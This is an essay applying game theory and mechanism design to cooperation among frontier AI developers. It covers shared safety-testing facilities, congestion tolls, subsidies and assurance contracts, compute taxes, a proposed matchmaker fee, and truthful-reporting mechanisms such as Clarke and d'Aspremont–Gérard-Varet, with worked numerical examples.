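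Fujii gives a stronger example, a class of games with diminishing returns in which each player's payoff is exactly what it adds to total welfare. The best equilibrium in these games is always fully efficient when types are public, but may reach only 63 percent of the best possible welfare when types are private and independent. In both cases, the worst equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible welfare. If types are correlated, that guarantee fails, and the worst equilibrium may reach only a share proportional to 1/√n.

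A mediator who already knows the players' types can restore full efficiency in these games by privately advising each player what to do, but one who has to ask the players for their types may not be able to. In one of Fujii's two-player examples, the first player would lie whenever its answer affected the advice to the second, and the best any mediator can achieve is about 80 percent of the optimum.

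### Small doubts can decide which equilibrium survives

Private information can also matter when developers are almost certain of each other's costs. Suppose two developers would each pay c to test alone and the facility still costs 50. Sharing lowers the total cost whenever c is above 25. When c is public and between 25 and 50, sharing and testing alone are both equilibria. The potential is 75 when they share and 2c when they test alone, so sharing has the lower potential only if c is above 37.5.

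| Cost of testing alone | Total saving from sharing | Confidence needed to join | Lower potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 80% | Testing alone |
| 37.5 | 25 | 50% | Neither |
| 45 | 40 | 20% | Sharing |

Suppose that in the first row there is a 1 percent chance that A's contracts prevent it from using the facility. If A is free to join, its computer sends B a confirmation. B's computer acknowledges it, A's computer acknowledges that reply, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

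If B receives nothing, either A cannot join or the first message was lost. The first explanation is slightly more likely, so B is less than 50 percent confident that A will join. It needs to be 80 percent confident to join, so it tests alone. If A sends a confirmation and hears nothing back, it is slightly more likely that B never received the message than that B's reply was lost, so A tests alone too. The same reasoning applies however many messages they exchange, so neither developer ever joins, even though A is free to join 99 percent of the time and their computers usually exchange dozens of messages.

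If testing alone cost 45, a developer would need only 20 percent confidence that the other would join. B could then join without having received any message, as long as it expected A to join when free to do so, and sharing would remain an equilibrium. Testing alone would also be an equilibrium. Eliminating it would require the opposite kind of doubt, a small chance that A had to use the facility whatever B did.

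This is a version of Rubinstein's 1989 email game. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) uses the same pattern of information and reviews the theory that developed from such examples. In 1997, Kajii and Morris called an equilibrium of a game with public payoffs robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium close to it. In a nearby game, players are very likely to have the original payoffs and to know their own, but may have any beliefs about each other. Ui later showed that an equilibrium of a potential game is robust if it alone maximizes the potential.

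Morris and Ui also extended this result to games with weaker versions of a potential. Oyama and Takahashi proved a converse for most two-choice games in which joining becomes more attractive as others join. In these games, an equilibrium in which everyone joins is robust only if one of these weaker potentials favours it. At a cost of 30, sharing is therefore efficient but not robust.

Global games, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, give the same cut-off with a shorter argument. Suppose testing for a new hazard costs c, which is between 0 and 75. Each developer sees only its own estimate of c, which has a small random error. A developer with an estimate far below 25 tests alone whatever its competitor does, and one with an estimate far above 50 joins. Between these is a cut-off at which a developer is indifferent between testing alone and joining. A developer at the cut-off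 thinks its competitor's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it expects its competitor to join with probability one half and expects joining to cost 37.5. The cut-off is therefore 37.5, and as the errors shrink this becomes the only equilibrium.

The global game is probably a better guide to how companies behave than the email game, because it doesn't require anyone to reason through dozens of acknowledgements. Its prediction still depends on developers having only private estimates. If both committed to the facility at the same public meeting, each would know that the other would take part, and they could share it at a cost of 30.

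The robustness results so far start from a game with public payoffs. Morris and Ui extend them to games that already have private types. If each player's incentive to take a higher action increases with the others' actions, and a single Bayes–Nash equilibrium has the best expected potential, that equilibrium is robust. In the example with high and low types, the robust equilibrium is the one in which high types join, with an expected potential of 63.75 compared with 65.

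That margin is small. If a high type could test alone for 42 instead of 45, high types joining would still be an equilibrium and would still cost less on average, 57.5 against 62, but the equilibrium in which they test alone would now have the lower expected potential. The equilibrium in which high types join exists when their cost of testing alone is above 37.5, but it has the lowest expected potential only when that cost is above 43.75. Uncertainty about the other developer's type raises the cut-off because a high type that joins may have nobody to share with.

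Morris and Ui's definition of robustness also allows players' choices to be correlated in ways that an outside analyst cannot see. In their opening example, two players should choose the same action in one situation and different actions in another, but neither knows which situation they are in. An analyst would expect each to earn 1/2 on average, whatever they do. But in a nearby game, each player has a private clue that is almost uninformative by itself. The clues are related to each other and to the situation so that the players coordinate almost perfectly and earn close to 1.

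The same could happen with developers that hire the same evaluators or read the same unpublished incident reports. A designer might correctly estimate what each company believes about costs and still fail to predict whether the companies will join together.

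## Prices, subsidies and guarantees from a designer who does not know the payoffs

A designer who runs a shared computing cluster can measure how long jobs wait without knowing what each job is worth to the team that sent it. Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, showed that for road traffic, measuring delays can be enough to set efficient prices. The planner doesn't know how much any driver gains by getting to work, but charges drivers on each road for the delay they cause others in current traffic and adjusts the charge as traffic changes.

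In Pigou's example, a fraction u of all jobs goes to the cluster, and each of them waits u days. An extra job slightly delays every job already on the cluster, and these delays add up to u days, so the toll is set to the equivalent of u days of waiting. A team on the cluster now faces the equivalent of 2u days, counting its own delay and the toll, against 1 day elsewhere. Teams leave the cluster while 2u is above 1 and return while it is below 1, so half of all jobs end up there. The toll is then equivalent to half a day, and the average delay falls from 1 day to 0.75, the lowest possible.

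The same rule works when only each team knows how long its other machines would take. Suppose these times are spread evenly between zero and one day. Without a toll, half of the teams use the cluster. Total delay is lowest when a third of them do, and the rule produces that share without anyone calculating it. At a load of 1/3, the delay plus the toll is 2/3 of a day, and a third of the teams have alternatives slower than that. If the designer fixed the toll at 1/2, the right figure for the first case, only a quarter of the teams would use the cluster.

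The toll works because it makes total delay a potential function. When a team whose alternative takes θ days moves one job to the cluster, total delay changes by 2u − θ. The team's own cost, including the toll, changes by the same amount, so any move that lowers the team's cost also lowers total delay.

*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) covers any set of actions whose effects on others the designer knows. Users reach the efficient arrangement from any starting point, whatever their private preferences, if the combined external effects are concave. For a single facility, this roughly means each extra user adds at least as much harm as the one before. Congestion meets the condition when delays rise at a constant or increasing rate.

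The toll can create a potential function even where the original game had none. Early drivers delay late ones but not the reverse, so a game in which drivers choose when to travel may not converge without a toll. Sandholm's toll charges early drivers for the delay they cause, which restores convergence. A test facility with a backlog has the same asymmetry, so a slot in March should carry an extra charge for the delay it causes in April.

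Once the load settles, the designer knows the efficient load and can switch to a fixed toll, as long as demand stays the same. Such tolls are practical on roads. Singapore began charging drivers in 1975, and Sandholm notes that the electronic system it adopted in 1998 can vary charges with congestion.

### Tolls for a few large developers

The 2002 and 2004 results assume so many users that none of them noticeably affects the total. With only three frontier developers, each would affect it a great deal. If each runs a third of the jobs and schedules them centrally, it already bears a third of the delay its jobs cause, and a toll of 1/2 charges it again for that part. The three would then send only 37.5 percent of their jobs to the cluster, for an average delay of 0.766 days. That is better than the 0.8125 days without a toll, but the right toll is 1/3.

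The designer could correct this by sharing the revenue equally among the three. Each developer would get back a third of what it paid, so a toll of 1/2 would affect its choices like a toll of 1/3, and the load would settle at one half. The correction is exact only when the developers are the same size. Otherwise the designer has to set a different toll for each, which requires knowing who sent which job.

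A second assumption is that a user's private benefit depends only on its own choice. Suppose a day's delay harms one developer ten times as much as it harms another, because the first is about to release a model. The harm a new job does then depends on whose job it delays, so the designer again needs to know a private payoff. Sandholm allows the harm from delay to vary between kinds of use, such as email and videoconferencing, if the designer knows the harm for each kind. A facility could similarly charge by type of test, but not by how urgently a particular company wants its results.

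The designer may need private information to set prices, as the earlier example of the leader and the follower shows. Suppose the leader loses 28 when the follower learns its methods, which is enough to keep the two joining and leaving forever. The follower's presence also saves the leader 20 on the bill, so the net harm to the leader is 8, and the follower pays that amount. The leader receives 20, which is what its presence saves the follower. Sharing then has a net cost of 28 for each company, less than the 45 and 30 they would pay for testing alone, and the cycle stops. But the designer had to set a separate price for each company and know a loss that only the leader can estimate.

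Tolls also take time to work. Drivers can change their route every morning, but developers with annual contracts would take years to reach an efficient load, and their models and testing needs would change long before then.

Harm to people outside the game is the hardest part to price. Sandholm extends the rule to a polluting industry, where each firm pays for the damage that one more unit of its output does to everyone else. The designer can set this charge without knowing any firm's production costs, but it must know the damage. Suppose that releasing a model a month early adds somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 to the chance of losing $1 trillion. The correct charge is then anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. The designer can learn what an early release is worth to developers by watching how they respond to the charge, but it can't learn how dangerous the release is that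 way. A few years without a catastrophe would hardly help it choose between the two figures.

### Paying developers for what they save each other

At a facility with a fixed cost, each new user helps the others, so a price based on externalities becomes a subsidy. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm 2005) covers this case without assuming many small users. The designer pays each user an amount equal to the benefit its participation currently brings to the others.

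In the two-developer example, a second user cuts the first user's bill from $50 million a year to $25 million. The designer therefore pays each developer $25 million a year when both use the facility, and pays nothing to a developer that uses it alone. With these payments, total cost is again the potential function, whatever the developers' types.

The first of this subsidy's two drawbacks is its size. Two users each pay 25 and get 25 back, so the designer pays the entire bill. If developers always chose the cheapest arrangement, the subsidy would cost the designer 37.5 a year on average, to save 10 compared with the better equilibrium without a subsidy.

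It also leaves bad equilibria in place. Two low types have the lowest total cost, 40, when they test separately. If they start out sharing, each has a net cost of zero and would pay 20 after leaving, so neither leaves. Sandholm relies on the occasional mistakes of logit response to bring developers to the lowest total cost in the long run, but this can take a very long time. If a developer chooses an option that costs 10 more about once in 150 decisions, then under the same model it will choose one that costs 20 more about once in 22,000. With one decision a year, the two low types would probably never leave.

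Sandholm himself prefers payments based on reports when a designer can easily collect the reports and assign users directly. Those conditions fit a facility with three customers better than a road network.

### Guarantees and conditional contracts

A guarantee costs much less than a subsidy when the only obstacle is doubt about whether others will join. If the designer promises that a lone user of the facility will pay no more than 44, a high type pays 44 if it joins alone, 25 if its competitor also joins, and 45 if it doesn't join. Joining is then best whatever it expects its competitor to do, so the equilibrium in which nobody joins disappears. The designer pays 6 when exactly one developer is a high type, which happens half the time, so the guarantee costs 3 a year on average.

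A subsidy of 6 for every user would also make joining the best choice for every high type, but the designer would pay it even when two high types share and neither needs help. The expected cost would be at least 6.

Neither policy ensures that low types join. A guarantee with the cap at 44 cannot attract them, because they would pay 25 even if their competitor also joined, but only 20 if they stayed out. The subsidy of 6 lowers each developer's bill to 19 when both join, but a low type still stays out unless it expects its competitor to join whichever type that competitor is. The designer could ensure that everyone joins by charging each user 19 regardless of how many there are, which would cost it 12 a year.

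An assurance contract avoids the expense of a lone user. Each developer can sign a promise to use the facility, which is binding only if both sign. Two high types then share the facility, and any other pair tests separately. A high type loses nothing by signing, but it also gains nothing if its competitor doesn't sign, so a high type that expects this is indifferent. In a dominant assurance contract, the designer removes this indifference by paying 1 to a developer that signs alone, so high types always prefer to sign. A low type doesn't sign just to collect the payment, because half the time its competitor is a high type that also signs, and the low type would then have to use the facility and pay 25 instead of 20.

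The table gives expected annual figures. Total cost covers both developers and the designer.

| Terms | Who joins | Total cost | Designer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | High types, or nobody | 57.5 or 65 | 0 |
| Lone user pays at most 44 | High types | 57.5 | 3 |
| 6 to every user | High types, or everyone | 57.5 or 50 | 6 or 12 |
| 19 per user, however many | Everyone | 50 | 12 |
| Contract binds only if both sign, with 1 for a lone signer | High types | 55 | 0.5 |

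The conditional contract is better than the guarantee on both counts in this example. A guarantee makes more sense when the facility has to open before anyone knows who will use it, or when the public benefits even if only one developer tests there.

The designer still needs some idea of the developers' costs. It can set the cap at 44 only because it knows that high types have a cost of 45. A cap of 46 would leave the bad equilibrium in place. If high types' cost might be as low as 40, the cap would have to be about 39, and the expected payment would rise to 5.5.

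Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024), in *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*, add the subsidy back to the players' costs when they measure the price of anarchy, so shifting costs to the designer does not by itself improve the ratio. On this measure, the guarantee lowers the ratio from 1.37 to 1.21, and the flat price of 19 lowers it to 1.05. A dollar counts the same whether the designer or a developer spends it, so a funder with a limited budget also needs the last column of the table. Balcan and colleagues prove that finding the best subsidy is computationally hard in large games, though a designer with data from many similar games can learn a good one. With only two or three developers, a designer can compare the options directly.

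Their model of shared maintenance also gives a reason to subsidise more than testing. The owner of a component may avoid even a free inspection, because the owner may have to pay to repair any fault it reveals. Developers could avoid a shared test for the same reason, so offering to pay for part of the repair might bring in more of them than making the test cheaper.

### Changing the price of compute

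Instead of pricing a facility, a designer could try to change the price of compute itself. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, gave an early analysis of this idea. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning a race, and safety. A developer's odds of not causing a disaster are

s = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ,

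and performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β. A high θ means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

If a developer doubles both uses of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5 and rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues computed equilibria for identical developers and found that making compute more expensive improves safety if θ is above α/β and makes the race more dangerous if θ is below it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so a designer doesn't know whether to tax compute or subsidise it. The same uncertainty applies to a discount on pooled compute if developers can divert the compute to capability research.

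Jensen and colleagues modelled what happens when developers pay different prices for compute. Making compute almost free for one developer could reduce the chance of disaster to as close to zero as they liked, because its competitors could no longer keep up and it could spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy to one developer, however, could raise the chance of disaster. Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer usually helped only if it was much more safety-conscious than its competitors, and often did harm if it was only somewhat more so.

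These results assume that the designer can observe the developers' types, information a real designer lacks. The prize in the model is also fixed, so a developer that is far ahead has no reason to keep improving performance. A real company with almost free compute might keep improving because a more capable AI system earns more. A designer that created such a company would have given up competition for restraint that might not follow.

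### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that developers would use voluntarily. It would find developers that could gain by sharing compute, data or research, arrange the deal and charge a fee. Because such deals speed up the race, the fee would equal the expected damage from the acceleration. The matchmaker would spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

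The proposal builds on a model by Tan in which the leader deploys once its project's value V reaches a threshold. Let I be the cost of deploying, S the follower's share of the value, D the loss in a catastrophe and π the probability that deployment is safe. Fear of being overtaken leads a developer to deploy at

V = I/[(1 − 2S)π],

but deployment is worth its risk only above

V = [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

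With I = 10, S = 0.2, D = 100 and π = 0.8 (dollar amounts in billions), these thresholds are about 21 and 47. Between them, developers deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this interval the Suicide Region. Alignment research raises π, and in this example the interval disappears once π reaches about 0.967.

The correct fee may be more than developers are willing to pay. Suppose the 80 percent chance of safety comes from two years of research at a constant rate of learning. Losing a year of that research then adds about 16 to the expected damage, using the slope at two years. Suppose also that project values grow by 10 percent a year and that a deal raises the value of two projects, worth 30 each, by 5 percent. By Kapelko's formula, the deal speeds up deployment by a year in total, so the fee is about 16. The two developers gain only 3 from the deal, so they refuse it.

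A smaller deal would not help, because the gain and the fee shrink in proportion. With these numbers, developers would pay the full fee only if each project were worth more than about 160, far above the Suicide Region. Kapelko's working hypothesis is that large developers gain much more from cooperation than they would pay in any reasonable fee. That seems unlikely when the harm from a catastrophe would be several times a project's value, which is when the tax matters most.

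If developers refuse, the fee prevents a harmful deal, but the matchmaker collects nothing for research. Kapelko's proof that the Suicide Region closes in finite time assumes a steady flow of deals. The matchmaker could lower its fee to 3, but the deal would still add 16 in expected damage, so the research would have to prevent more than five dollars of expected damage per dollar spent to offset it.

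Developers could also meet through the matchmaker and then deal with each other directly. Kapelko proposes excluding them from future deals, which deters them only if they expect many more deals before the race ends. Kapelko acknowledges that some alignment research makes models more capable. If the share of such work exceeds a critical level, arranging more deals makes the situation worse, however well the matchmaker sets its fees.

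### Which compute should go to safety

Even a designer that could order more safety work would have to decide which other work to cut. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a developer that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. As in Gan's model of racing developers, the chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff is 75 percent if nothing changes. Here a regulator tries to lower that risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each new capability is delayed.

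If customers give up as much as 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff, safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to about 51 percent with the same loss of services. Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that follows, and customers give up less at the start, when models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

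Taking compute from capability research also helps by slowing progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it delays the point when capability research ends and frees its compute for other uses. This delay is a serious drawback if all of that compute can then serve customers, and in that case customers should give up compute now. Capability research should give up compute too if none of it can serve customers later because the company built its data centres for training. In Gan's main case, the recommendation changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of the compute after the takeoff.

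That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute, a developer loses less by cutting research than by cutting service to customers, however much customers can use later. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with at least 62 percent in 2025. Those figures include free users and internal work, so the research share could be above or below 64 percent. A developer also loses less by cutting research if the regulator demands so much safety work that customers are left with little compute, or if each further loss of service hurts customers much more than the last.

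Much of this information is private. A developer that wants to protect its research has reason to claim that its training chips will serve customers well later, and a regulator could hardly check this in advance. Gan avoids the problem by assuming a single developer that has no aims of its own and whose compute use the regulator can observe and control. His results therefore suggest what a designer should aim for, but not how to get competing companies to choose it.

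Safety work that also advances capability makes it harder to set a rule in advance. Gan compares 13 assumptions about how safety research works and has the regulator choose fixed shares of compute before learning which is true. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chance of catastrophe under the regulator's rule is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best fixed rule tested for that case. When safety work advances capability, the gap reaches 5.9 points in the main case. New capabilities then arrive sooner than the regulator expected and customers lose less, so the regulator could have required more safety work within the same limits.

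The same overlap would weaken a subsidy for shared safety compute. A developer would choose the safety projects that also improved its models, so the designer would be paying for part of the race to build more capable models. Gan notes that even an observer who can see how a company uses its compute may struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

### When a weak requirement lowers safety

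A designer who cannot set the right price might require a minimum level of safety instead. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make a product less safe. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue.

Suppose two companies equally split revenue of 4 for each unit of safety in the final product. A company that raises safety by x units pays x². Each company then adds one unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company earns 3 after costs.

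Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6, below the 2 that the companies had chosen voluntarily. The general-purpose developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach 1.6 anyway. The specialist spends 2.56 to comply and still makes a profit of 0.64. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.2, and safety falls to 1.6.

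In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. One slightly above 2 raises safety, because the specialist would refuse to take part unless the developer also invested. These cut-offs depend on the equal split. In the main model, the companies instead bargain over their shares after the regulator announces the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules can backfire in a wide range of cases where the general-purpose developer would otherwise invest in safety and the specialist would make a profit.

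Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the general-purpose model has to reach a safety level of 1.2 and the final product 2.4, each company adds 1.2 units and earns 3.36. Safety improves, and both companies earn more than without regulation. Without the rule, each invested too little because it received only half of the revenue its work created. The rule assures each company that the other will do its part.

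A shared test facility, which the model does not include, could create the same temptation. If every product had to pass a basic shared test before release, a frontier developer might cut its own earlier testing and leave the companies that build on its model to find and fix the faults. A designer could guard against this by also setting a minimum for the developer's own tests, at least as demanding as the testing it already does voluntarily.

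## Asking developers to report their costs and values

A designer that doesn't know developers' costs can ask for them. Each developer would report what it would pay to test alone, and the designer would use the reports to decide whether the developers share the facility and what each pays. Economists call this a mechanism, which is a rule announced in advance that turns reports or actions into decisions and payments. Tolls based on observed traffic need no reports, but they suit many small users better than two or three large ones.

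The developers may not answer honestly. In the two-developer example, the facility costs $50 million a year, a high type can test alone for $45 million and a low type for $20 million, and each type is equally likely. Suppose the designer opens the facility unless both developers report being low types. Two high types pay $25 million each, and in a mixed pair the high type pays $40 million and the low type $10 million. An honest high type therefore pays $32.5 million on average. If it claims to be a low type, it pays $10 million when its competitor is a high type. When its competitor is a low type, the facility stays closed and it pays $45 million to test alone. Its average payment is then $27.5 million, so it can save $5 million on average by lying.

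A mechanism is incentive compatible if each developer does best by reporting truthfully. The designer also wants an efficient decision, which here means sharing unless both developers are low types. The participation constraint requires that no developer expect to do worse by taking part than by staying out. Budget balance requires the developers' payments to cover the cost of the facility without outside money. A designer can often achieve some of these aims together, but not always all of them.

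### The revelation principle

Developers could also bargain, bid in an auction, exchange offers or follow any number of other procedures. The revelation principle lets the designer study all of them at once. It states that the outcome of any equilibrium of any procedure can be reproduced by a mechanism in which developers report their private costs and values directly and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

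Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why a designer can replace any procedure with one that has the same equilibrium outcome and gives participants no reason to lie about their costs and values. The designer asks for confidential reports, works out what each reported type would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If a developer could gain by lying to the designer, it could also have gained by acting like a different type in the original procedure, so the developers' original behavior would not have been an equilibrium.

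The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version of the principle to Gibbard in 1973 and notes that several researchers independently extended it to Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Researchers use these direct mechanisms to find the best achievable result, not to describe real institutions, and then look for a realistic procedure that produces that result.

The principle also implies that if no honest reporting scheme can achieve the designer's aims, no negotiation or auction can achieve them in equilibrium either. But the argument assumes that the designer uses the reports only as promised. A developer might hesitate to tell a government agency its true costs if the agency could later use them to set the developer's fees.

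### A charge for changing the decision

Under the Clarke mechanism, also called the pivotal mechanism, honesty is each developer's best choice whatever the other reports. Each developer's starting share is 25. At that price, sharing saves a high type 20 and leaves a low type 5 worse off, so the designer opens the facility if at least one developer reports being a high type. A developer whose report changes the decision pays an extra charge equal to the loss that change causes the other.

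When a low type is paired with a high type, the low type would rather test alone, and the facility opens only because of the high type's report. The high type therefore pays 25 plus a charge of 5. The low type still pays 25, so it would rather stay out if a refusal means that everyone tests alone.

If only two costs were possible, developers would report honestly even without the charge. The charge matters when a developer's cost may fall between the two. Suppose a developer can test alone for 28. Sharing with the low type would save it 3 but cost the low type 5, so the two should test separately. Without the charge, the developer would claim a cost of 45 to get the facility opened. The charge raises its cost of sharing to 30, so it prefers to test alone.

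The designer collects 55 from a mixed pair for a facility that costs 50. It cannot give the extra 5 to the low type, because a high type sure that its competitor was also a high type would then claim to be a low type and collect the money. This problem is general. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet recount in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* that, under fairly general conditions, every efficient mechanism that makes honesty best whatever others report must pay each participant the others' total reported benefit, adjusted by an amount that participant's own report cannot affect. Such payments seldom add up to zero.

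### Payments based on expected benefits

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet balance the budget by requiring less of the mechanism. Honesty has to be best only on average, given each developer's beliefs about the others and assuming that the others are honest. Let rᵢ be developer i's report, and let gᵢ(rᵢ) be the benefit that the other developers can expect from the decision when i makes that report. With n developers, developer i receives

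tᵢ = gᵢ(rᵢ) − [1/(n − 1)] × the sum of gⱼ(rⱼ) over the other developers.

Each developer i receives a payment gᵢ, which the other developers fund in equal shares, so the payments always add up to zero. Developer i's report affects its own benefit from the decision and gᵢ, which together equal the group's total expected benefit. The designer chooses the decision that is best for the group according to the reports, so developer i does best by reporting truthfully.

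In the example, again starting from equal shares, a high type's report ensures that the facility opens. The other developer is equally likely to gain 20 or lose 5, so its expected benefit is 7.5. A low type's report opens the facility only if the other developer is a high type, so the other developer's expected benefit is ½ × 20 = 10. In a mixed pair, the high type therefore pays the low type 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, bringing the high type's final bill to 27.5 and the low type's to 22.5.

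The budget now balances, but the low type still pays more than 20 and would refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite identify this as a general weakness of the mechanism, since a participant that knows its own type may expect to do worse than with no agreement. The designer also has to know the probabilities to calculate the payments. The formula assumes that types are independent, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call very restrictive. They prove that a weaker condition is enough when each participant has a finite number of types, although the payments are then different.

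### When all the aims can be met

The designer can check whether any voluntary scheme can pay for itself by calculating the most such a scheme could collect. We again assume that everyone tests alone if any developer refuses. Under the efficient rule, a low type shares only when its competitor is a high type, which happens half the time. Sharing then saves it 20, so it will pay at most 10 on average.

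A high type that reports truthfully always shares, which saves it 45. If it claimed to be a low type, it would share half the time, saving 22.5 on average for a payment of 10. Lying would therefore leave it 12.5 better off than testing alone. Telling the truth must leave it at least as well off, so the designer can charge it at most 45 − 12.5 = 32.5. Each developer is equally likely to be either type, so the two together pay at most 10 + 32.5 = 42.5 on average. The facility opens three quarters of the time, at an expected cost of 37.5.

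The table repeats the calculation for a low type that could test alone for 10.

| | Low type's cost is 20 | Low type's cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most a low type will pay on average | 10 | 5 |
| Gain to a high type from claiming to be low | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Most an honest high type will pay on average | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Most the designer can collect from both | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Expected cost of the facility | 37.5 | 37.5 |

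When the low type's cost is 20, an efficient voluntary scheme exists. For example, two high types can pay 25 each, while in a mixed pair the low type pays 17.5 and the high type pays 32.5. A high type then pays 28.75 on average if it reports honestly and 31.25 if it lies. The expected total cost of testing is 47.5, which is the optimum, compared with 57.5 in the best equilibrium with an equal split. The low type's payment in a mixed pair can be anywhere between 15 and 20. Below 15, high types would pretend to be low types, and above 20, low types would refuse.

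A low type has a cost of 10 and refuses to pay more than that, but high types still lie if the price for low types is below 15. The designer needs outside money of 5 a year to make sharing efficient in every case. Without it, the best option is a lottery for mixed pairs, in which the designer opens the facility two times out of three and charges the low type 10 and the high type 40. The risk of having to test alone is just enough to stop a high type from claiming to be low.

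The expected total cost is 43.3 with the lottery, and the optimum is 42.5. The outside money of 5 would therefore reduce the total cost by only about 0.8, and the rest would be a transfer to the developers. A funder with other uses for the money might prefer the lottery.

### When costs can take any value

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that, without outside money, no mechanism for trade between a seller and a buyer is efficient, incentive compatible and voluntary if their private values can lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Two developers sharing a facility face the same problem. Suppose A books the facility for 50 and sells B access. If A would otherwise spend a on testing alone, it needs at least 50 − a from B, and B will pay at most b, its own cost of testing alone.

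If each developer's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50, their formula puts the smallest outside payment that would make efficient sharing possible at about 8.3 a year. Without outside money, the best rule has developers share only when their separate costs add up to at least 62.5, instead of 50. This rule still captures 84 percent of the possible saving.

A simple procedure can produce this result. Each developer offers a contribution, the facility opens if the offers cover the bill, and the designer refunds any excess equally. In one equilibrium, each developer offers two thirds of its true cost plus about 4.2, so a developer with a cost of 45 offers about 34. Developers understate what the facility is worth to them to pay less, so the facility sometimes stays closed when opening it would have saved money.

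The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier example, with costs of 45 and 20, because no values in between are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example and warn that even a small probability spread over the whole range would rule out full efficiency. Real developers' costs surely vary across such a range. But the theorem doesn't imply a large loss, and a scheme designed for two typical costs might still work well most of the time.

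The theorem also requires doubt about whether sharing is worthwhile. If everyone knows that both developers' costs are above 25, the designer can charge each of them 25 without asking for reports. The theorem further assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a participant however much it has already spent. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the participants' preferences too strongly. Their result may matter for a start-up short of cash, but a bill of 25 million probably barely changes what the next dollar is worth to a company that spends billions on compute.

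### Larger groups

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study a group voting on a proposal that needs every member's agreement, when each member privately knows what it would gain or lose. They prove that if these gains and losses are independent across members, then under mild conditions the probability that the group agrees to an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows.

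Suppose developers could set up an incident-reporting network that costs 25 a year per member and works only if everyone joins. It would replace monitoring that costs each developer either 45 (a high type) or 20 (a low type), with equal probability. The network saves money overall if more than a fifth of developers are high types, which is almost certain in a large group. Each high type therefore expects the network to go ahead even if they claim to be a low type, so the designer can charge hardly anyone more than 20. The table uses the same method as before.

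| Developers | Most the designer can collect | Expected cost of the network | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.50 | 37.50 | None |
| 3 | 61.88 | 65.63 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 81.25 | 93.75 | 12.50 |
| 5 | 100.78 | 121.09 | 20.31 |

A third developer is enough to make outside money necessary, because the network's cost rises with its membership. If a facility instead costs 50 however many developers use it, three users pay less than 17 each, and even low types join without any mechanism. The result is therefore more worrying for evaluators' time and compute than for software or a facility with spare capacity.

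### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

These calculations assume that a developer cares only about how much it pays. If a low type in a mixed pair pays 15, the lowest price at which high types still report truthfully, it saves 5 and its competitor saves 10. But it will refuse if each dollar its competitor saves costs it more than 50 cents in lost business. The designer could ask developers to report this harm too, but each would then have a reason to exaggerate it.

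A developer may also benefit from a facility it refuses to join. Suppose a funder keeps the facility open for any high type, even if the other developer refuses to join, and the facility publishes methods that cut an outsider's testing costs by 10. A low type will then pay only 10 to join a high type, and the designer is again short by 5 a year. But if customers come to expect tests from the shared facility, staying out might cost a low type more than 5 in lost sales, in which case it would accept even an equal split.

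A facility's value to one developer can depend on facts that another developer holds. Suppose the high type in the Clarke mechanism claims to have found a new hazard that would raise its competitor's cost of testing alone from 20 to 45. If the designer believes the claim, it concludes that sharing helps the competitor and no longer charges the high type 5. The high type therefore has a reason to invent the hazard, and the competitor may be unable to check the claim.

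Developers may also coordinate their reports. Under the Clarke mechanism, the low type in a mixed pair could claim to be a high type. Its own bill would stay at 25, while its competitor's would fall from 30 to 25, and the two could share the 5 saved. A mechanism with a balanced budget is safer for the designer because the two developers' payments always add up to the facility's cost. In a larger group, though, some members could still agree on reports that shift costs to the others.

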